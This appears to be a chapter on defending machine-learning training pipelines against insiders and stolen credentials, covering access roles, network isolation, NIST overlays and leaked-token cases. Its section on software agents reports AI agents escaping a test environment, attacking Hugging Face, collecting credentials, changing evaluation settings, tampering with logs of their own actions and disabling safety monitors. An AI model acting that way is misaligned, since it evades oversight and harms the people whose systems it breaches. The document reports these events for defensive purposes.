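Access rules limit who can change a training record, while provenance records can show who changed it, but usually only after the damage is done. Two old security principles cover most of what a training pipeline needs. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive process so that no single person or account can complete it alone.

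Least privilege isn't enough without separation of duties. If a data engineer's job is to build, test and install the detector, least privilege allows the engineer access to all three stages because the job requires it. Separation of duties means that somebody else installs the detector.

Programs, like people, should have only the access they need. NIST's (2026) outline of guidance on predictive AI applies this principle of least privilege to services, AI agents and pipelines. It suggests giving each training pipeline and monitoring agent its own identity, and restricting service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. If three engineers and a nightly training job share an account, the access log can show that the account changed a label, but not which of them was using it.

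### Roles in the pipeline

The invented organisation with 2,000 machines might divide access like this:

| Role | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Add new records to the log store | Read, change or delete stored records |
| Analyst | Add labels under their own name | Edit records or overwrite earlier labels |
| Data engineer | Propose changes to the feature code | Approve their own changes or write to the log store |
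| Training job | Read an approved snapshot and save a candidate model | Read live logs, change data or install a model |
| Release approver | Accept or reject a snapshot or a candidate model | Alter either one, or approve their own work |
| Deployment service | Install a model whose hash matches an approved one | Train or modify models |
| Training-store administrator | Maintain the storage and backups | Label data, approve releases or delete records alone |
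| Administrator of monitored machines | Run the organisation's computers and servers | Log in to the training store |

A snapshot is a fixed copy of the data from the training window. If the job read live logs instead, somebody could alter them after approval but before training. The approver can't read 280 million records, but can check how many came from each machine, whether any days are missing, and whether the hashes match the ones the sensors signed.

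The last row matters because people who administer the monitored machines already control what those machines send. If they could also log in to the training store, they could create misleading traffic and then delete the evidence. An intruder who took over one of their accounts could do the same.

The release approver also needs test data that the analysts can't edit. Otherwise, one wrong label could distort both the training and the test, as in the log-monitoring system described earlier.

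### One attempted change

Suppose a data engineer at this organisation wants the detector to ignore one machine.

1. The engineer tries to delete the machine's records. The log store refuses, and the refusal appears in its access log.
2. The engineer proposes a change to the feature code that leaves the machine out. A second engineer has to approve it and should notice, but suppose they don't.
3. The training job reads a snapshot with records from 2,000 machines and produces features for 1,999. An automatic count would stop the run here, if somebody had thought to include one.
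4. Without that count, the candidate model goes to the release approver, who tests it on recorded attacks. The test reveals the gap only if one of the attacks involves the missing machine.
5. If the approver accepts the model, the version history still names the engineer and the reviewer, and the organisation can reinstall the previous model once someone discovers the problem.

If the engineer had held every role, the first attempt would have worked. Dividing the roles gives colleagues several chances to catch the change, but most of those chances depend on someone being careful or having built the right check.

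Dividing roles as shown in the table mainly protects against misuse of write access and false labels. It gives much less protection if the same engineer sends unusual traffic from an office computer, which takes no special permissions.

### A separate network for training

The organisation can also put the log store, the training computers and the model store on their own network. A firewall at the edge blocks every connection that isn't on a short allowlist. In the invented organisation, the list might have three entries: records coming in from the sensors, labels coming in from the analysts' software, and approved models going out to the detectors. A stricter version uses a data diode, which physically carries data in only one direction.

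The firewall keeps an intruder on an office computer from connecting to the log store to guess passwords or look for flaws. Training computers run a lot of outside software, and if some of it turned out to be malicious, the firewall would also limit what it could reach.

Government guidance increasingly recommends this kind of isolation for AI work. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that these include least-privilege access, single-use infrastructure, and strict allowlists routed through a monitored gateway. NIST has also drafted security recommendations for AI data centres. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes them as covering access, management, computation and storage. A network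 detector needs nothing as large as a data centre, but the same four headings would suit a small training server.

None of this stops poisoned traffic, and neither does zero trust, because the traffic arrives by the approved route. Each day the sensors deliver 10 million records over a connection the firewall allows, and a hijacked machine accounts for 5,000 of them. Blocking the connection would keep out the poisoned records, but it would also leave the detector with nothing to learn from.

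Holding new data on the approved route before training on it could help. Kloft and Laskov suggested a hold of about 24 hours, and a longer one would give investigators more time. The median intruder goes unnoticed for 14 days, so if the invented organisation held every record for that long, about half of intrusions would be discovered before the detector learned anything from them. However, the detector's baseline would always be two weeks behind, so a new but harmless service would cause false alarms for two weeks longer. The hold would do little against espionage, where the median time to discovery is 122 days.

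### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, according to a company statement quoted by Futurism. The South China Morning Post reported that the intern belonged to a team that develops advertising technology. ByteDance said the episode did not affect its commercial projects, online operations or large language models, and that it had reported the intern to the intern's university and to industry associations.

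The size of the damage is disputed. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) gives a headline figure of $10 million. TechNode (2024) reports online claims that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost millions of dollars, but ByteDance called these claims exaggerated. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the loss, and social media posts are weak evidence for a large one.

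TechNode also comments that companies often give interns critical roles. Least privilege would have helped if the intern could reach training jobs unrelated to their work. If their work required changing training jobs, a second person's approval would have been better protection.

### Why sabotage of a detector would be hard to notice

ByteDance's case involved advertising research. An insider who poisoned a working network detector would probably be harder to catch, because the detector would fail to raise an alert and analysts spend their time on the alerts they receive.

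If the organisation later discovers a theft that its detector missed, poisoning is one possible explanation but not the most likely, because detectors often miss attacks even when trained on clean data. To show that poisoning was the cause, investigators would need the old model and its training data. After a long intrusion, a 90-day log store might no longer hold that data.

Even complete records might not show intent. If a model at Littleton had learned to treat the intruders' sessions as normal, the logs would look the same whether or not the intruders had meant to influence it.

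Companies also have little reason to publicise such a case. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 and confirmed the dismissal in October, after a report had circulated on the messaging service WeChat. The number of public cases is therefore a poor guide to how often insiders tamper with training.

### Software agents as insiders

An insider can also be a program. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained access to a cluster of computers inside OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), adds that agents changed evaluation settings on its research computers. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach only a week later, as Forlini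 (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and agents had tampered with the logs of their own actions. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks. His reason, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, even if it isn't malicious. Nadella wants the controls kept outside the model, so that it cannot grant itself permissions, according to NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026). Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* gives the example of a model that may recommend a transaction but not approve it.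 By the same rule, an agent that runs retraining jobs could propose a new detector, and a person would decide whether to install it. The concern extends beyond cybersecurity tests. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring during ordinary coding work in October.

### NIST's control overlays

NIST is working on more detailed guidance as control overlays. Each overlay adapts SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to one kind of technology. The planned overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes predictive AI as using statistics and machine learning on past data to predict future outcomes. It lists classification as an example, so the predictive AI category seems to include network detectors.

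The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and was renamed Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), an executive order from September requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents published before then keep their old wording.

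In January, NIST planned to publish a draft of the predictive overlay by the third quarter of its fiscal year, which ended in June. In May, a NIST manager expected the draft that summer and final guidance by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). When NIST renamed the project in October, its page still offered the January outline for download and mentioned no later draft. The overlays will be voluntary, since NIST presents them as a starting point.

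The January outline lists eleven controls as examples and names nearly fifty more that NIST might add. Several correspond closely to the roles and the separate network described above:

| Control | Status in the outline | Use in a detector's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-06) | Described | Limits people, services and agents to the access they need |
| Baseline configuration (CM-02) | Described | Records the approved settings for data, pipeline and model |
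| Quality metrics (SA-15(01)) | Described | Keeps a model out of service until it meets set standards |
| Access restrictions for change (CM-05) | Proposed | Limits who can alter the pipeline |
| System partitioning (SC-32) | Proposed | Separates the training environment |
| Restrict inputs to trusted sources (SI-10(05)) | Proposed | Accepts records only from known sensors |
| Provenance (SR-04) | Proposed | Tracks where data and components came from |

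The outline doesn't name separation of duties, possibly because the list is unfinished and NIST assumes that the organisation already has the standard NIST controls for moderate-impact systems, which include separation of duties. But a team that worked only from the overlay could give every account the minimum access and still let one person take a model from training to deployment.

One of the outline's two worked cases resembles the industrial detectors discussed earlier. In it, a model predicts failures from data produced by an organisation's own equipment, and the organisation updates the model according to what maintenance turned out to be necessary. Restricting inputs to trusted sources wouldn't protect this model from a compromised sensor, because the sensor is itself a trusted source. According to the outline, automated monitoring should also identify poisoning attempts. That seems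 optimistic, given that the attacks in the industrial experiments succeeded because each change was too small to raise an alert.

### Slower retraining

If the invented organisation has one detector for the whole network and retrains it weekly, somebody has to approve one model a week, which is manageable. With a separate baseline for each machine, there would be 2,000 approvals a week. At two minutes each, they would take about 67 hours, close to two people's full-time work. Per-machine baselines are therefore the hardest to check by hand, even though they are the ones a single insider can influence most.

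It would be more realistic for people to approve the training code and its thresholds, and to review only the baselines that have changed by more than a set limit. If 1% of 2,000 baselines did so each week, an approver would have 20 to review. The limit should apply when each baseline is compared with a much older copy, as well as with last week's.

For routine retraining, waiting a day or two for approval probably does little harm. Azizi and colleagues left a smart-device classifier unchanged, and it worked well for about six months before its accuracy began to slip. Delay matters more when a faulty new model is missing attacks or raising too many false alarms for analysts to handle. The organisation could let any one authorised person restore an earlier approved model, while still requiring two people to install a new one. An insider could abuse that to bring back a weaker detector, so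 the whole team should get a notice whenever someone restores a model.

### Small teams

Many organisations don't have eight people for the eight rows of the table. One employee may run the network, label the alerts and maintain the detector. Giving that employee a separate account for each role helps against an intruder who steals one account, but not if the employee is the attacker.

A manager who isn't an expert could approve releases if the pipeline produced a short summary of which machines are missing, which test attacks the new model failed to catch, and who changed labels. An outside security firm could approve them with more skill, though its staff would then be insiders too. Buying a detector that the vendor trains avoids some of the work, but the detector still has to learn what is normal on the customer's network.

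A language model may be too easily persuaded to serve as a second reviewer. In the investigation of the OpenAI agents, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used AI to help analyse what the agents had done. Its chief scientist told The Indian Express that the analysis was often swayed by the agents' own reasoning, calling it "very credulous". A reviewer like that might also accept the accounts employee's story about large transfers. Nadella recommends having a different model or an independent mechanism check high-impact actions. That is better than letting a model check itself, but NDTV Profit notes that using several models can't remove every risk.

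### Collusion and careless approval

Two people who collude can defeat a rule that requires two people, but the organisation can limit which pairs are able to do so. In a team of five where anyone can approve anyone else's change, any of the ten possible pairs could defeat the rule. If three of the five can only propose changes and the other two can only approve them, only six pairs could. An insider who asks a colleague for help also risks being reported.

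Reviewers probably approve harmful changes through carelessness more often than through conspiracy. Suppose each reviewer misses a harmful change 30% of the time. Two reviewers working independently would both miss it 9% of the time. But if the second sees that a trusted colleague has approved the change and doesn't look closely, the combined miss rate stays near 30%. Hiding the first decision until the second reviewer has decided takes almost no extra work and keeps the rate closer to 9%.

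## How do stolen or exposed credentials undo these controls?

Dividing up access to a training pipeline works only if people can't use one another's accounts. A secret is a password, token or key that grants access to a system, and anyone who copies one gets the same access. An outsider with a data engineer's token can propose changes to the feature code, and the log will show the engineer's name. If the outsider also has the release approver's token, they can approve the resulting model.

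One machine may hold both tokens. Malware called Shai-Hulud 2 collected secrets from thousands of computers used in software development. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, analysed what the malware took from 6,943 of them and reported in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that about 30% held more than ten secrets and 5% held more than 100. Most of the machines analysed were servers that build and test software automatically, not personal workstations.

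### Where secrets collect

Data scientists often work in notebooks, files that store code together with its output. Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* calls them by far the most leak-prone type of file. If someone prints a token while testing a connection, the notebook can save the token in its output, where it may remain even after they delete the line of code.

People also commonly leave credentials in configuration files. The security firm Hush Security examined about 82,000 public configuration files that connect AI coding tools to other services. In 12% of the credential fields, someone had typed in the credential itself, according to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026).

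Nobody is there to type a password when a scheduled retraining job runs at night, so teams often store one for it. The password sometimes belongs to a service account that several people and jobs share. TechTarget reports that after intruders accessed secrets on Hugging Face's app-hosting service in 2024, the company removed tokens shared across whole organisations, partly to make actions easier to trace.

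Credentials can also be exposed on shared training servers. According to Aikido's *huggingface-hub is vulnerable to Information Disclosure*, Hugging Face's client software often saved tokens in files that other users of the same machine could read, until an update in 2026. A colleague with an ordinary account on that machine could have used such a token to act as its owner.

Keeping code private doesn't prevent credentials from being exposed. GitGuardian found that internal code repositories were six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, and that 28% of incidents began outside repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that GitGuardian's counts depend on its detectors and that a detected secret may no longer work.

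### A storage link valid until 2051

In July 2020, a Microsoft AI research team put a link containing an access token in a public GitHub repository so that others could download its image-recognition models. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the token opened the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data. It also gave "full control", so anyone with the link could have deleted files or replaced the models that others were downloading. The token was due to expire in October 2021, but its owners extended it to 2051. Microsoft cancelled it in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported the exposure.

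Microsoft (2023) confirms that the token was too permissive and says that no customer data was exposed, but doesn't mention write access. Neither company reports any tampering. Microsoft's scanner had detected the link, but Microsoft wrongly marked the finding as a false positive.

### Tokens that can change datasets

Later that year, researchers at the security firm Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for exposed Hugging Face tokens. Some of the tokens they found allowed changes to 14 datasets that people downloaded tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*). To show what a token could do, the team created a model page called "test" in Meta's Llama account.

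Another security firm, Truffle Security, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face in 2026 and found 221,303 working credentials. Ayrey reports in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* that 787 were tokens for Hugging Face itself. Most of these had been copied in with text or code from elsewhere, but 63 belonged to people who had left their own token in a dataset they published. Anyone who downloaded one of those datasets might have been able to use the token to alter it.

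In August 2026, the same firm retested 10,616 leaked keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and found that about 88% still worked. The working keys it could date had a median age of five years, according to Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*.

Some leaks mainly threaten confidentiality. In November 2025, SecurityWeek reported that Wiz had found leaked secrets at 65% of leading AI companies with a presence on GitHub. Some of those secrets could have exposed training data or private models. Read access alone doesn't let an attacker alter training data, but it would give them the detailed knowledge assumed in many poisoning experiments.

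### When intruders used what they found

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got in through a malicious dataset, which ran code on a dataset-processing machine. They then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later reconstruction covering about 17,600 actions in four and a half days. In its disclosure, Hugging Face reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but doesn't say whether the agents changed the internal datasets they reached.

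Four months earlier, attackers had used stolen credentials to change software that many AI developers install. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP first published an altered version of Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to AI models, installed Trivy automatically on its build server. The attackers took LiteLLM's publishing tokens from that server and used them to release two malicious versions under the project's name. Any pipeline that installed one of those versions would have run the attackers' code, though nobody reported altered training data.

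The cases differ in what the credentials allowed:

| Case | Credentials exposed or stolen | Permission to change things | Tampering reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft storage link, 2023 | One token | Yes, according to Wiz | None |
| Hugging Face tokens, 2023 (Lanyado) | 1,681 working tokens | 655 | Only the researchers' test page |
| Hugging Face tokens in datasets, 2026 (Ayrey) | 787 working tokens | 237 | None |
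| AWS keys, 2026 (Truffle Security) | About 9,300 working keys | At least 768 with full control of a company account | None |
| LiteLLM, 2026 (Help Net Security) | Publishing tokens | Yes | Two malicious releases |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 (Hugging Face) | Several service credentials | Not stated | None found in public models or datasets |

In the two counts of Hugging Face tokens, between 30% and 39% could be used to make changes. "None" in the last column is weak evidence that there was no misuse, because the researchers who counted tokens and keys checked whether they worked, not whether anyone had already misused them. Changes made by a careful thief would also look like the owner's.

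### What each control limits

A vault is a service that stores secrets and releases them only to approved programs. Notebooks and configuration files need only the secret's name, so there are fewer copies to steal, and the vault can log each request. But a program may leak a secret after receiving it. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, examined 972,546 AI apps and flagged 936 that followed the official advice on storing secrets but seemed to print them in logs that anyone could read. A manual check of 500 of these confirmed 94 leaks, which suggests about 175 in total. Masking secrets in logs would stop many of these leaks.

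AI agents make credentials harder to protect because a secret that a program prints can enter the text the language model reads. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that existing detectors don't cover this kind of leak. A safer design keeps the secret in a separate program that makes the request for the agent. A misled agent could still send that program a harmful request, so the program has to restrict which requests it accepts.

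Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen token is useful. A retraining job can prove its identity when it starts and receive a token that works only for that job and expires soon afterwards. Microsoft recommends an hour or less for storage links like the one its researchers published. An hour is still enough for an automated attack. The compromise of LiteLLM lasted roughly 40 minutes and exposed secrets from thousands of companies. An intruder who controls the machine running the job can also collect each new token as it arrives.

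Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but many credentials allow far more than one job needs. Hush Security found that 53% of the credentials whose scope it could classify gave access to an entire organisation, account, workspace or database.

Rotating a secret means replacing it and cancelling the old one. This cuts off a thief even if nobody has noticed the theft, but it can't undo changes the thief has already made. Organizations often don't do this. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026. Deleting a secret from a file is no substitute for rotation, because older versions usually remain in the file's history. Hush Security found 243 configurations where someone had removed a secret from the current version but not from earlier ones.

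Scanning catches secrets that people leave in files, ideally before they share the files. It should cover code, notebook output, logs and container images (packaged copies of a program and everything it needs to run). Gu and colleagues found that one official app's image contained a working team's token, which had spread to the images of 76 other apps.

Scanners also miss some credentials. GitHub's default check doesn't block database login strings or private keys, according to Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue*. Most scanners look for recognisable formats, so they often miss an ordinary password typed into a command. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports 2,539 secrets in settings files where the coding agent Claude Code had saved commands that developers told it not to ask about again.

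### A year against an hour

In the invented network of 2,000 machines, a program delivers the sensors' records to the log store. The table compares two tokens it might use, assuming that an intruder steals each one as soon as it is issued:

| | One-year token with write access | One-hour token that can only append |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly retrainings while the token works | 52 | At most one |
| Stored records the thief could change | All 280 million in the training window | None |
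| False records added at the sensors' normal rate | 10 million a day | About 417,000 in total |
| Cleaning up | Check every stored record or restore a backup | Remove the records from that hour |

If the organisation took the median 14 days to notice the intruder, the one-year token would have worked for the whole period, including two retrainings, while the one-hour token would have expired on the first day.

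The second token is much safer, but an hour could still be enough to plant a backdoor. The 417,000 records are 0.15% of the training window, and in Spelter and colleagues' tests on password-guessing attacks, a backdoor worked every time with a share equivalent to 14,000 records. This thief can also invent records that no real connection would produce, which someone who can only send traffic can't do.

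The log store could stop a thief from adding false records with a stolen delivery token by accepting only batches that a sensor has signed. The thief would then also need a sensor's signing key.

### Why signing keys need separate protection

Signatures reveal tampering by an intruder who has only write access, because an altered record no longer matches its signed hash. An intruder who also has the signing key can sign a new hash, and the altered data will pass verification. If one account has access to both the data and the key, stealing its credentials is enough to get past both the write restrictions and the signatures.

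Each Azure storage account has a key that signs access tokens like the one Microsoft's researchers shared. The signing happens on the user's own computer and Azure keeps no record of it, so someone who steals the key can create new tokens without the administrators knowing. Wiz says that attackers have used this to keep access to accounts they had broken into. Cancelling one of these tokens means replacing the account key, which also cancels every other token signed with it.

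Even large companies lose signing keys. In September 2023, Microsoft published the results of its investigation into how the hacking group Storm-0558 had obtained one of its keys. Private keys also turn up in public. Gu and colleagues found 662 cases of RSA private keys in AI apps, more than any other type of secret. These keys can be used for signing or for logging in to servers.

A hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key, makes a key much harder to copy. The people who manage it shouldn't have write access to the log store. An intruder who takes over a sensor could still use its module to sign false records, but only until the organisation regained control of the sensor. A separately managed ledger also helps because it keeps the original batch's hash, which would reveal a replacement.

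Replacing a stolen signing key is harder than replacing a password. The organisation has to stop trusting anything signed with the old key after the theft, so it needs to know when the theft happened. If it can't find out, it may have to discard genuine data or compare every batch with an independent copy.

### Traffic that needs no stolen secret

The accounts employee who sends large but harmless transfers doesn't need these credentials, and neither does a hijacked camera sending traffic the network already allows. The pipeline automatically collects records of what they send, no matter how narrow and short-lived its own tokens are.

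Changing passwords and ending open sessions can remove an intruder who depends on a stolen staff account, but the traffic the intruder has already sent stays in the training data.
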